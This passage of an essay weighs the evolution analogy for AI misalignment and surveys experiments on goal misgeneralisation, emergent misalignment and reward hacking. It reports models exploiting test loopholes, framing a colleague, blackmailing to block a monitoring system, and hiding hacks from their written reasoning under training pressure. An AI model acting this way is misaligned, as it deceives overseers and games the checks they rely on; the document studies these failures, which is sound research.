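Yudkowsky and Soares defend this premise in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than...*, a page on the book's website. Sperm and egg banks gave people a chance to have far more offspring than before, and hardly anyone queued to donate. They also ran an online poll with a hypothetical offer. For one dollar, a million children around the world would each be born with one of the respondent's chromosomes. Of more than 1,500 respondents, 48.9% refused. At a price of $10,000, only 30% accepted.

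The website puts the offer's value at about 21,739 children, a million divided by the 46 chromosomes in a human cell. The correct figure is twice that, because a child gets only 23 chromosomes from each parent. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously. Yudkowsky's Twitter followers are not a representative sample, the offer came from "a shady superbeing", and some people may have accepted out of altruism.

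Some critics reply that humans have done very well by evolution's standard, since there are billions of them and most want children. But fitness is reproductive success relative to others in the population, so growth of the whole population does not show that any particular desire tracks fitness. Wanting two children is also quite different from wanting as many as possible.

*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, contains a better objection. Selection could be described as favouring mating, hunting, gathering, making allies and avoiding disease, and people do want roughly those things. On this description, selecting for X did produce creatures that want X. However, a desire to mate spread only because it led to children, and contraception lets people satisfy that desire without having children. One such case is enough to support the weak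 conclusion.

### The two chains, link by link

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes describes the parallel that the argument assumes, in which an outer process edits an inner one. Gradient descent edits a program that plays Pac-Man, and natural selection edits the brain. But the steps between the edit and the behaviour differ in the two cases.

Suppose that ripe fruit was a good source of energy and that people who ate more of it left slightly more children. Genes that contributed to eating more fruit became more common. In each child, those genes helped build a tongue and a brain in which sugar triggered a reward signal. The child tried many foods, and the signal strengthened whatever behaviour had just led to it. The child learned where the fig trees were and grew up wanting figs. A descendant who tries a drink sweetened with sucralose gets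 the same signal and comes to want the drink.

Training has fewer steps than natural selection. A person or a program scores a language model's answer, and gradient descent changes the weights directly. After many rounds, the model's computation may include something that works like a goal, such as helping the user or winning the user's approval. Once developers release the model, its weights usually stay fixed, and it applies the same computation to new situations.

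| Link | Natural selection | Training | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| conduct → score | surviving offspring, over a lifetime | a loss for every word, or a reward for every attempt | partial |
| score → change | some genes become more common in a population | every weight of one model moves along its own slope | partial |
| change → mechanism | genes guide the growth of a brain | the weights already define the computation | none |
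| mechanism → motive | innate rewards teach each person afresh | no separate stage; the motive, if any, is in the weights | none |
| motive → conduct in new conditions | the person acts and goes on learning | the model acts, usually with fixed weights | partial |

The first two links match only in the equations they share. The next two do not match at all unless training is compared with learning over a lifetime instead of with evolution, which is a different analogy.

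In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope objects to the argument's last link. Defenders of the argument treat prehistory as training and the modern world as deployment. Pope answers that modern people learned their desires from modern food and company, not in prehistory, so they are a fresh training run in a new environment. Other critics make the same point about ice cream. A person has to taste it and get the reward before going out of their way to find more. The lesson for AI would then be only that developers should not reward bad behaviour. These critics admit that this is hard, because the reward often comes from another trained model whose exact preferences nobody knows.

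This works for ice cream and sucralose but not for contraception. When the pill went on sale in 1960, many people who had grown up without it started using it because they already wanted to have sex without having a child, and the pill gave them a new way to do so. Their position was much more like that of a released model, whose motives are in place before its options change.

### The genome objection

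Critics of the analogy focus mainly on the middle of the chain, where natural selection changes genomes and training changes weights. A human genome has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so it can hold at most six billion bits. A brain has about a hundred trillion connections. Even at one bit per connection, the genome would be more than 16,000 times too small to list them. It can specify the general structure of the brain and its innate rewards, but the rest has to be learned. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel, and they note that training has none because it sets each weight directly.

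Selection also could not have favored a desire for genetic fitness. No prehistoric human had the concept, so nobody could want it, and selection cannot act on a trait that does not vary. Genes could hardly have supplied the concept either. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, early humans saw and heard nothing from which they could have inferred that DNA exists, so a desire to spread it would have required an innate model of DNA. Genes need to specify much less for people to want food or avoid pain, because people sense both directly.

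The critics conclude that we can infer little about training from the human failure to want fitness. For a comparable failure in AI, developers would have to choose only a network's architecture and a few settings, such as the learning rate, and then hope that it came to value honesty on its own. Real developers correct a model's behaviour throughout training. A language model also learns some concept of honesty from large amounts of human text before anybody rewards it for being honest.

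This explains why people lack one particular desire, but it is a weaker reason to expect better of AI. Defenders of the analogy answer that people now have the concept of fitness, and most still don't want fitness. That answer is not very strong either, because people learned about genes from books, with no reward for acting on the knowledge, and selection has had only a few generations to respond.

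Hubinger and colleagues also explain human desires by the computation they save, an explanation that does not depend on the size of the genome. A child who cared only about reproduction would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of having offspring twenty years later. Disliking pain takes far less computation, and it works as a proxy for reproduction because selection has in effect already done the calculation.

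The same pressure could act on a neural network. Working out whether an answer will really help a user is harder than checking whether it resembles answers that people liked. If the two nearly always agree in training, a network with limited computing power may do better with the easier check. In both natural selection and training, the cause would be that an easier proxy leaves more computation for everything else. The conclusion that training tends to produce proxy goals therefore counts as causal, but provisionally. Nobody has shown how strong this pressure is in training, and Hubinger and colleagues say only that it might exist.

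The genome's small size may affect whether a system has goals at all. A short genome favours compact designs, and a brain that plans is a compact way to produce many different behaviours. Hubinger and colleagues think this may have favoured planning brains in evolution. Training lacks that particular pressure, but limits on a network's size can still favour compact solutions, so the difference is one of degree.

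### Same conduct, different motives

Defenders of the analogy have a more general reply to the genome objection. Whatever object the process changes, it responds to conduct and leaves the motive behind the conduct undetermined. Hubinger and colleagues write this in two lines, assuming that the network does whatever is best by its own objective:

θ\* = arg max E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = arg max E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

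Here θ stands for the parameters and π for the policy, which is what the network does in each situation. In the first line, training selects the parameters whose policy scores best on the base objective. In the second, the network selects its policy using its own objective, O_mesa. O_mesa does not appear in the first line, so it can affect the score only through the policy it leads to.

Their example is a maze in which every door is red. Suppose a network gets one point for each door it reaches in 100 mazes. A network that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would both score 100, so we could not tell them apart by their scores. In 100 new mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the first could again score 100, but the second would score zero.

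Putting blue doors into the training mazes would solve this problem, but other pairs of motives are harder to separate. In another example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A network that wants light and a network that wants to press the button both press as often as they can, so they receive the same reward, even though it comes only when the lamp lights up, which in principle shows that the reward is for light.

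This link is logical, not causal. If a score depends only on conduct, two motives that lead to the same conduct in every scored case get the same score. This holds whether genes, weights or a schoolteacher's marks carry the score's effects. *Close encounters with scientific analogies of the third kind* (Nappo, 2021) gives another case, besides Galton's machine, in which such a link makes an argument resilient to differences of detail. The economist Thomas Schelling placed dimes and pennies at random on a checkerboard. Whenever fewer than a third of a coin's neighbours were of its own type, he moved it to the nearest place where at least a third were. The coins often ended up in separate neighbourhoods. Coins, unlike people, have no preferences, but this hardly weakens the inference that mild preferences can segregate a city, because the result follows from the rule.

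The weak conclusion is resilient in the same way. The genome objection does not affect it, since the size of the genome has no bearing on whether equal conduct gets an equal score. The likeness it rests on can also be recognised beforehand: on both sides, something persists because of what it did in the past and then acts in new circumstances. By the five-step test, the weak conclusion is therefore a non-causal analogy. The reasoning in Nappo's own cases always goes backwards, from a shared outcome to a shared set-up, as Galton's did, and Nappo leaves open whether science has examples that go forwards. The evolution argument would go forwards, from the shared fact of scoring by conduct to its consequence for motives.

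A conclusion about AI that follows logically from facts about training does not really need support from human evolution. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue from training methods alone that AI systems could learn misaligned goals that carry over to situations beyond their training. The human case then serves mainly to show that this possibility is realistic.

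But the logic covers only the score, and the next step of training also depends on the network's internal arrangement. Suppose that a network multiplies its input by two parameters, a and b, and that the right answer for an input of 1 is 6. The network answers 4 both with a = 1 and b = 4 and with a = 2 and b = 2, so the loss, (ab − 6)² = 4, is the same in both cases. Yet one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01 changes the first network's answer to about 4.69 and the second's to about 4.33.

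When several motives are consistent with a network's training scores, the causes that determine which one it acquires include its starting weights, its design, the order of the examples and the bias of neural networks towards simple functions. In evolution, the corresponding causes were mutation, the genome's limited size, brain development and the foods and dangers of prehistoric life. Human desires are no guide to which motive a network will acquire unless the two sets of causes are of the same kind, and mostly they are not.

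### From possible to almost certain

Yudkowsky and Soares think failure is almost certain. A single example cannot support so high a probability by itself, so their conclusion depends on those causes. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* replies that human evolution is the only case we have of an outer process producing general intelligence. That is true, but it leaves a sample of one. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating probabilities from few trials, one failure in one trial gives a probability of two thirds that the next trial will fail too. Even this estimate assumes that the two trials are alike, which the critics deny.

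How predictable human desires were depends on how precise the prediction has to be. The dialogue's optimist thinks that aliens who had studied prehistoric humans could have predicted that a technological civilisation would care about sex and sugar, not gene frequencies. According to *And it was surprisingly good*, Yudkowsky grants that aliens could have foreseen a craving for fat, sugar and salt, but says they would not have foreseen ice cream, since bear fat with honey and salt flakes fits that description at least as well.

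Both are right, but the coarser prediction is more useful than Yudkowsky allows. In one scenario from the book, an AI that learned to please people finds that it can get more expressions of happiness by drugging them. A developer who had predicted only that the AI would seek signs of approval would not have foreseen the drugging, but would have known what kind of behaviour to look for and could have tested for it before release. This would be much less reassuring if the AI were too powerful to correct after one mistake.

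The amount of supervision matters too. The optimist argues that natural selection acts only on how many copies of a gene are passed on, whereas developers can specify billions of inputs and the outputs they expect. Each additional example can rule out some motives, as the blue doors would. The pessimist answers that a model trained this way has been optimized to seem good to the people who judge it, and that prehistoric humans would also have seemed good at maximizing fitness. More supervision does not help in situations it leaves out, or where the judges are wrong. How much room this leaves for unintended motives depends on the particular training method. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues that selective breeding is a closer biological comparison for training than natural selection is, since a breeder decides what to select for.

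On the five-step test, the strong conclusion is neither causal nor non-causal. Its link cannot be logical, because logic shows only that other motives are possible. The link cannot be a causal one carried over from evolution either, because the causal chains in evolution and training differ most at the steps where evolution turned reproductive success into particular desires. AI systems may still have strange and dangerous goals, but the argument for expecting them has to be based on how training works.

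### The sharp left turn

The evolution analogy is also used to make predictions about abilities. Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts a "sharp left turn", when AI systems begin to work very well in domains far beyond their training and become able to reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees do not. Soares also predicts that their alignment, or fit with the goals people intended, will fail to carry over to those domains. Humans reached the moon even though their ancestors were not selected for building rockets, and by then they also had contraception, which prevents the reproduction that selection had favoured.

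Pope accepts that human abilities leapt ahead, but attributes the leap to a cause specific to evolution. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only changes in the genome pass to the next generation. Humans also pass on some of what they learn through culture. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates for every step of natural selection. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than the genome. These are rough guesses, and an update to a brain is not the same unit as a change in gene frequencies. But even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, culture would still be about 100 times faster.

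AI developers have no reason to start millions of small learners, let each take a billion steps, make one small adjustment to the design and then delete them all. They put most of their computing power into one large training run instead. Researchers have tried milder versions of this two-level arrangement and found little use for them. In one method, the inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one, and later work matched its performance with almost no inner loop. Developers do train each new model from scratch, but it uses so much more computation than the last that reusing the old model's share would not produce a comparable jump.

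Pope compares evolution to a manufacturer whose cars sometimes explode because it has fitted landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers needn't worry that cars in general tend to explode. In Hesse's terms, Pope is appealing to the third requirement by arguing that the target lacks the causal relation that was essential in the source.

A reader of Pope's essay objected that humans have had at least two leaps, one that made them behaviourally modern and another once enough modern humans lived together. If so, the cause may be something general about intelligence, which AI could share. This is possible, but Pope's account can probably explain both leaps, because larger groups have more to pass on and more people to remember it.

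Others question whether AI training still lacks the two levels. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before they answer, so an outer process of training shapes an inner process of reasoning, which does much of the problem-solving. Whatever a model works out during a conversation is also lost at the end, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies, unless somebody saves the text or trains on it. This is closer to Pope's picture of animals before culture than anything he describes in AI. But saving text is easy, and developers were already training models on other models' output when he wrote. People can gradually preserve what models learn, so its effects need not arrive all at once.

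Pope does not rule out very fast progress. He says AI systems could bring it about by doing AI research or by seeking out new training data that makes them more capable. Either would be a feedback loop, but he expects both to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture and easier to study by experiment.

He also expects alignment to survive such advances. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent improvements in capability, and foresees no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairs, only problems that ordinary engineering can fix. This forecast is untested, as he acknowledges by urging researchers to measure the conflicts. The improvements he lists, such as a better optimizer or more efficient arithmetic, were also modest steps by human researchers, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if AI systems made much larger changes with little supervision. In *“Sharp Left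 Turn” discourse*, Byrnes, who ends up mostly pessimistic, attributes part of the disagreement to some writers imagining closely supervised systems and others autonomous ones.

The argument from human history that AI capability will leap fails at the fifth step of the test, because a known difference between humans and AI means that the cause of the human leap is missing in AI. A narrower conclusion still holds. If a system learns a great deal but regularly loses nearly all of it, keeping even a small part can speed up its progress enormously. This follows from arithmetic and holds for brains and computers alike, so the analogy is non-causal. To apply this conclusion to AI, somebody would have to find a large amount of learning that AI systems now lose and could suddenly begin to keep.

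The prediction that alignment will fail just as abilities leap ahead has even less support. Contraception let people satisfy their desires without increasing their fitness, but it arrived after human abilities had been growing for tens of thousands of years. The human case therefore shows that new abilities can expose a gap between conduct and motive, but gives no reason to think that the gap must appear at the moment of the leap.

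## Which properties of evolution does training share, which does it lack, and which are unsettled?

Both critics and defenders of the evolution analogy have listed the properties training does and does not share with natural selection. Counting the entries would settle little, as in the example of the earth and the moon. The table sorts ten properties by what people knew in late 2026.

| Property | Natural selection | Training | Part of the analogy |
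|---|---|---|---|
| local improvement without foresight | a mutation spreads if it helps now | each step follows the current slope | positive |
| selection on conduct | genes spread because of what their carriers do | the score depends on what the model does | positive |
| later change of environment | people now have sucralose and the pill | released models meet requests and tools that training lacked | positive |
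| a designer with intentions | none | developers choose the data and rewards | negative |
| fine control of parameters | selection reaches the brain only through genes | every weight moves along its own slope | negative |
| inspection of the inside | none | developers can read a model's written reasoning and partly work out what its network computes | negative |
| testing before release | none | developers try the model in many situations first | negative |
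| a stable target | the traits that help survival keep changing | fixed in next-word prediction, often moving in reinforcement learning | mixed |
| selection for self-propagation | genes that get copied more become common | no score rewards copying, but new models learn from old models' output | neutral |
| room to correct later | selection continues, but very slowly | developers can retrain a model while they control it | neutral |

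The negative rows show that developers have intentions, tools and tests that natural selection lacked. They don't show that these are good enough to give a model the intended goals. That question was entirely unresolved when the debate began, and experiments have since answered parts of it.

### Is fitness a target at all?

One critic of the analogy denies that natural selection ever optimized humans for fitness. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths has 36 pale moths, 48 intermediate ones and 16 dark ones. The gene variant for paleness makes up 60% of the copies of that gene. The breeder lets all the pale moths, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones breed, and the variant's share rises to 67.5%. Its relative fitness is 67.5/60, or 1.125, against 0.8125 for the dark variant. The breeder was aiming at paleness, and the fitness figures only measure how strongly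 the breeding favoured paleness.

The critic makes the same argument about wild moths. England's peppered moths were mostly pale until factories blackened some cities, where dark moths became common because birds overlooked them. When the air cleared, pale moths took over again. Selection can even lower average fitness. A bush that grows a trunk shades its neighbours and spreads, but once every plant has a trunk, all of them spend energy on wood instead of fruit and leave fewer offspring than the bushes did. On this view, selection favoured a long series of different traits rather than a single thing called fitness.

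The critic then uses the analogy to support the opposite conclusion, arguing that people still want roughly what selection favoured. In a 2022 poll, only 22% of respondents neither had nor wanted children. People also limited family size long before the pill. Foragers who could not carry several small children often practised infanticide, and in one Bolivian group 54 of 141 newborns were killed. On this view, training an AI to care about human welfare would be like selecting people to care about their children, and people have kept caring about theirs even as human abilities have grown enormously.

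A defender of the analogy accepted most of the biology but thought it changed little, because the tactics that get rewarded also change in reinforcement learning. A program that learns the board game Go by playing against other learning programs may win at first with a crude trick, then lose with it once the others learn to counter it, but it is still training to win. The critic objected that the goal of winning stays constant in Go, whereas bacteria only sometimes gain by producing a toxin and at other times gain by not producing it. The defender replied that positions that win against one opponent may lose against another, much as a trait that helps survival in one place may harm it elsewhere.

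The defender also pointed out that causation runs in different directions in the two moth examples. The breeder picks a colour and arranges for moths of that colour to reproduce. In the wild, the surroundings determine which moths survive, and this determines the population's colour. This reply makes survival and reproduction a better candidate for the target in nature than any colour.

The weak conclusion depends very little on this row. A score based only on conduct does not determine motives, whether or not the scoring criteria change, and the critic accepted this. The row matters more for how predictable the motives are, because a changing target can produce a mixture of drives, each suited to the conditions when it formed. A developer could avoid this by keeping the target fixed, but developers currently train a language model to predict text, then to give answers that people like, and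 often to pass automatic tests as well.

### What developers can do

In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill called evolution a fine analogy for showing that training does not automatically produce what it rewards, but a bad one for judging how difficult alignment is. Developers are trying to make AIs that pursue the intended goals in unfamiliar situations, whereas natural selection had no comparable aim. Developers can also observe an AI in a wide range of situations, including some chosen to make it misbehave. They can shape it in finer detail, look inside it, and train it away from any general desire to replicate or gain power.

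A defender of the book answered that these differences concern the whole process of developing an AI, while the analogy concerns a single training run, in which an optimizer works through the data and nobody intervenes. The analogy shows only that the link between training and the resulting preferences is complicated. The book's further premises are that the people who examine the results and try again will find some faults hard to spot and others hard to patch. The worst faults may appear only after an AI has reflected for a long time, modified itself or built other AIs.

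Another reader replied that hardly anyone would read the chapter so narrowly. If the chapter is about a single run, the book still has to explain what happens when people look at the results and make adjustments.

The distinction is useful, even if the chapter does not draw it clearly. It removes testing and inspection from the dispute about natural selection. Fine control and the choice of rewards remain in dispute, because fine control belongs to gradient descent itself and developers choose the rewards before a run begins. The distinction also means that the strong conclusion depends on two claims that researchers can test: that faults are hard to spot and that patches do not hold.

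Fine control is central to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), which concludes from the genome objection that gradient descent "forces a much closer and more predictable relationship" between the training data and the resulting behaviour.

The objection is sound, but controlling a model's weights does not guarantee control over its behaviour. When selection favoured finches with longer beaks, body size rose too, because the two traits varied together. A gradient step that changes a scored behaviour can likewise change an unscored one that depends on the same weights.

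Several critics therefore prefer selective breeding as the source, since breeding, like training, has a designer. Dogs make this analogy look reassuring, because compared with wolves they have smaller adrenal glands, less of the stress hormone cortisol and a strong hormonal response to human faces, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. But breeders who wanted flat-faced pugs and bulldogs also produced dogs that struggle to breathe.

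Evolution and training can both favor traits that exploit an observer's blind spots. Tigers are bright orange because their prey cannot easily tell orange from green. Hunting selected for fur that deer would overlook, even if other animals could easily see it. The people who judge an AI's answers have blind spots too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

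A more serious objection is that breeding leaves out the later jump in available options. A dog has only the choices its owner gives it, whereas humans went from gathering food to remaking their environment. An AI that began as a chat assistant and became able to take control of a country would undergo a similar change. Developers could not fully test how it would behave after that change, because giving an AI a little power at a time does not show what it would do with a great deal, and an AI told during a test that it had vast power would be unlikely to believe it.

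Breeding is therefore the better basis for conclusions about what developers can achieve under conditions they control. Human history is the only one of the two that includes such a jump, but it provides just one case, which had different causes.

### Coins, cheese and trees

In 2019, the network that seeks red things instead of doors was a thought experiment. Nobody had shown that a trained system would keep its abilities in new conditions and use them for something other than the intended goal, so that property was still neutral in Hesse's sense.

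In 2022, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles as skilfully as before, but it ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end. They called this goal misgeneralisation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes their definition, in which an agent "retains its capabilities out-of-distribution yet pursues the wrong ...". "Out-of-distribution" means in conditions unlike those of training. The reward had been correct throughout, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin.

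*Institutional AI* (2026) describes two similar experiments. In one, agents learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, they ignored it and still navigated competently to the corner. In the other, agents earned reward by chopping trees. While they were clumsy, chopping faster always brought more reward. As they improved, they cut down the whole forest and earned nothing for a long time before finding a sustainable rate.

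The tree example is the closest of these to human history, because the agents' own growing skill made an old habit harmful. Nobody had moved anything or changed the rule for earning reward. But the agents kept learning, so they could recover. Recovery is much harder for a system whose mistakes destroy its means of correcting them.

These experiments showed that the weak conclusion holds for actual trained agents in simple games with simple proxies. If a developer had thought to vary the coin's position during training, that could have prevented the problem, just as blue doors would have. The experiments did not show whether a language model could acquire much broader and worse tendencies from an ordinary training task.

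### When misconduct spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning a model on examples of programming help in which the code had security flaws and the user wasn't warned. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this spread from one narrow kind of misconduct to many others emergent misalignment. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine control of a model's weights gives fine control of its behaviour. Training moved every weight in the direction that made insecure code more likely, and this changed other behaviours too, much as the finches' body size changed along with the trait under selection.

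Developers do not normally put insecure examples into training on purpose, but reward hacking does arise by accident. A model hacks its reward when it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute studied whether reward hacking also spreads to other behavior. They trained four open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on difficult programming problems. The tests had three loopholes, one of which let a program exit before the tests ran and report success. The instructions described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, but the reward did not depend on obeying. All four models learned to use the loopholes under most settings.

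The effect on other behaviour varied. In the four runs with the worst misconduct, the models framed a human colleague for their own benefit in 4% to 27% of trials, but gave misaligned answers to one set of general questions only 1% to 2% of the time. When a model with 7 billion parameters learned about the loopholes from invented documents rather than from the instructions, it framed the colleague in up to 65% of trials. The largest model hardly changed, and its overall misconduct fell in one version of the experiment.

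Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They trained models on 103 programming problems whose tests had been changed so that correct programs would fail. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. Jose and Stastny also gave each model a score based on ten measures of misconduct. One measure used a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to stop its company from installing a monitoring system. In another, the model worked at a trading firm that would expand its AI program if one more human manager were caught breaking the rules, and the model could invent a violation. Misconduct rose when models began to cheat, but not in training runs where they never learned to.

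The researchers could prevent cheating from spreading to other misconduct by changing the instructions. During training, they told the models that their only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case, a technique known as inoculation prompting. The models still cheated, but their scores for other misconduct were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

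This result bears on the gap between conduct and motive. Both groups of models cheated and earned reward for it, but their instructions differed by a few sentences. What the models learned from cheating depended on how those instructions presented it. Developers could not have learned this from human evolution, because genes do not come with an explanation of why they spread. The remedy is not entirely reliable, since Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it in their models.

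### Are the faults hard to spot and hard to patch?

An inoculation prompt works only if a developer controls the later training. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to teach the model the same idea in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents, such as articles describing how reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The model appeared to accept the idea. It spoke well of reward hacking when asked directly, applied the idea to related tasks, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating.

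After the same reinforcement learning, these models behaved worse than models that had not been given the documents. Their misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, against 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents. If the documents had no effect, the probability that these four runs would have the four highest scores is 1 in 126, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Part of the difference may be due to the documents making the models cheat sooner, so that more of their training came after they had started cheating.

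When documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, models that learned to hack took on those views, as intended. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one, such as the link between cheating and other misconduct. In both cases, tests before the reinforcement learning had suggested that the model believed what it was supposed to, so the tests did not reliably predict the effect of later training. Jose and Stastny leave open whether such documents change what a model believes or only how it behaves when tested.

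In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied how tests can miss existing misconduct. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, some for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and then asked it ordinary questions and sea-themed versions of them. They also trained models on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations, and tested them with and without an instruction to write the answer as a piece of text in a Python program.

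| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 8.7% ("bored on a fishing trip") |
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

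The models had mostly learned from the harmless data when to behave badly. Training them afterwards on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation did not solve this either. Models that had learned from insecure code could then pass the standard tests but still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembled code. Inoculation prompts had the same weakness in these experiments, since a later instruction with a similar form could bring the misconduct back even if it meant the opposite. The effect was weaker, but did not disappear, when the training used the model's own answers or included written reasoning.

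Both claims behind the strong conclusion, that some faults are hard to spot and that some patches do not hold, therefore have some experimental support. That support is limited because the experiments were small and used older models, and the researchers did find the faults once they thought to include the right cue in the question. However, they knew what the bad data contained, and a developer who did not would have far more possible cues to try.

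### Training on written reasoning

Inspecting a model's reasoning can help with this problem, because a model that intends to cheat may write that intention there. Whether it keeps doing so depends on what the training scores. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case in which training acted on the reasoning itself, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures. Google analysed a small existing run, which did not contribute to any product, to estimate the effect of such training.

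Over the run, features typical of reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words to do with hacking became 61% rarer in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks grew in proportion to the features, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scorer, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning made the model mention its hacks less often.

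The case confirms the row on selection by conduct. Once the score depended on the model's written reasoning, that reasoning became another kind of conduct to select on, and training favoured reasoning that did not mention hacking. Natural selection similarly favoured tigers whose fur hid them from deer. Inspection is therefore a real advantage over natural selection, but developers lose some of it whenever the results affect the score.

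Developers can also accidentally train on a model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought (CoT). Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several such incidents at Anthropic. Redwood warns that after such training, people may miss ways a model games its training, or take deliberate misbehaviour for a mistake. It adds that Anthropic's own risk assessment did not rely much on the written reasoning.

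A model can also learn to hack silently for other reasons. Golechha and colleagues sometimes added a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. One model trained with this penalty learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. Oddly, misconduct spread more when there was no penalty and the model wrote openly about cheating.

### Inheritance and correction

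Natural selection favours any trait that leads to more copies of itself, including a drive to reproduce or dominate rivals. MacAskill rightly counts this as a difference, because no developer has to reward an AI for making copies of itself. However, developers often train new models on answers and reasoning that older models produced. A trait that leaves traces in that text could pass to the next model without anyone choosing it.

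Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that goals and values can pass from one model to another through written reasoning, even when somebody has filtered the text to remove them. This could happen even though developers select most model-written training text because it solves problems, and closely watch the smaller part meant to teach values. Redwood similarly argues that a new model could partly inherit silence if its training began with an older model's reasoning. AI models therefore have a form of inheritance. For natural selection in the full sense, some traits would also have to make a model's output more likely to enter the next round of training. That is possible, since developers prefer output from successful models, but nobody has shown that this preference favours a drive for self-propagation, so the row stays neutral.

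The row on later correction is the most disputed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers must solve alignment before an AI is powerful enough to defeat humanity, because after that a single failure would be fatal. They compare the situation to raising unfriendly dragons, which would be just as dangerous when fully grown even if they grew slowly. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody has any evidence about dragons, and that power comes in degrees. Microsoft, they say, would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar range, where people can observe problems and fix them, as engineers did with cars and planes.

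Slow growth helps if problems appear while they can still be fixed and the fixes work outside the tests. The experiments with fish recipes and insecure code show that neither condition is guaranteed. But people found the hidden misconduct and can now look for more, so the experiments do not show that correction will fail. In a comment on *a reply to macaskill on if anyone builds it everyone dies*, MacAskill describes the risk of an AI takeover as high but not extremely high, between 1% and 40%. He asks how anyone can be so sure that all the work people can do now, with AI's help and perhaps with extra time, will be insufficient, and no experiment so far justifies that confidence.

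### Is the analogy still needed?

Barnett and colleagues prefer to judge AI by how existing models behave rather than by a theoretical connection with evolution. They argue that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that were not in its training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this weak evidence, because developers repeatedly trained the models until they sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, which is possible but implausible without specific evidence.

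Ordinary good behaviour deserves less weight than the cookie example suggests. Someone could have talked to the model with the poisonous recipes for weeks and noticed nothing, as long as the sea never came up. But the misconduct in these experiments supports another claim by Barnett and colleagues, that most bad behaviour in AI models so far is recognisably human. Blackmail and framing a colleague are things people do, and are quite unlike the alien drives that Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

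Once an experiment has settled whether training shares a property with evolution, the analogy is no longer needed for that property. The coin experiment shows that a trained system can pursue something other than its intended goal, and it is more direct evidence of this than human use of contraception. Nobody could learn from evolution whether an inoculation prompt works or whether training on written reasoning backfires.

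No experiment has yet covered a system much more capable than the people overseeing it, so researchers have to reason about such systems from the models they have, which is another argument from analogy. Golechha and colleagues call their models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study in place of a harder case. They note that biologists can check in people what they find in mice, but nobody knows yet what future AI models will look like. In Hesse's terms, this analogy has a much stronger claim to be material than the analogy with evolution, because gradient descent changes the weights of a network in both current and future models. But a change of scale or method could alter the result, as it seems to have done among their own four models.

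Evolution provides an example, missing from the experiments, of a species whose options grew enormously after selection had shaped its desires. This is a reason to look for the same pattern in AI, but it does not show how likely the pattern is. The agents that learned to chop trees went through a very small version of it. Researchers could test larger versions by giving a language model new tools and permissions step by step and recording which of its habits stop serving their purpose.

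## Do corporations and superintelligent agents work by the same causes?

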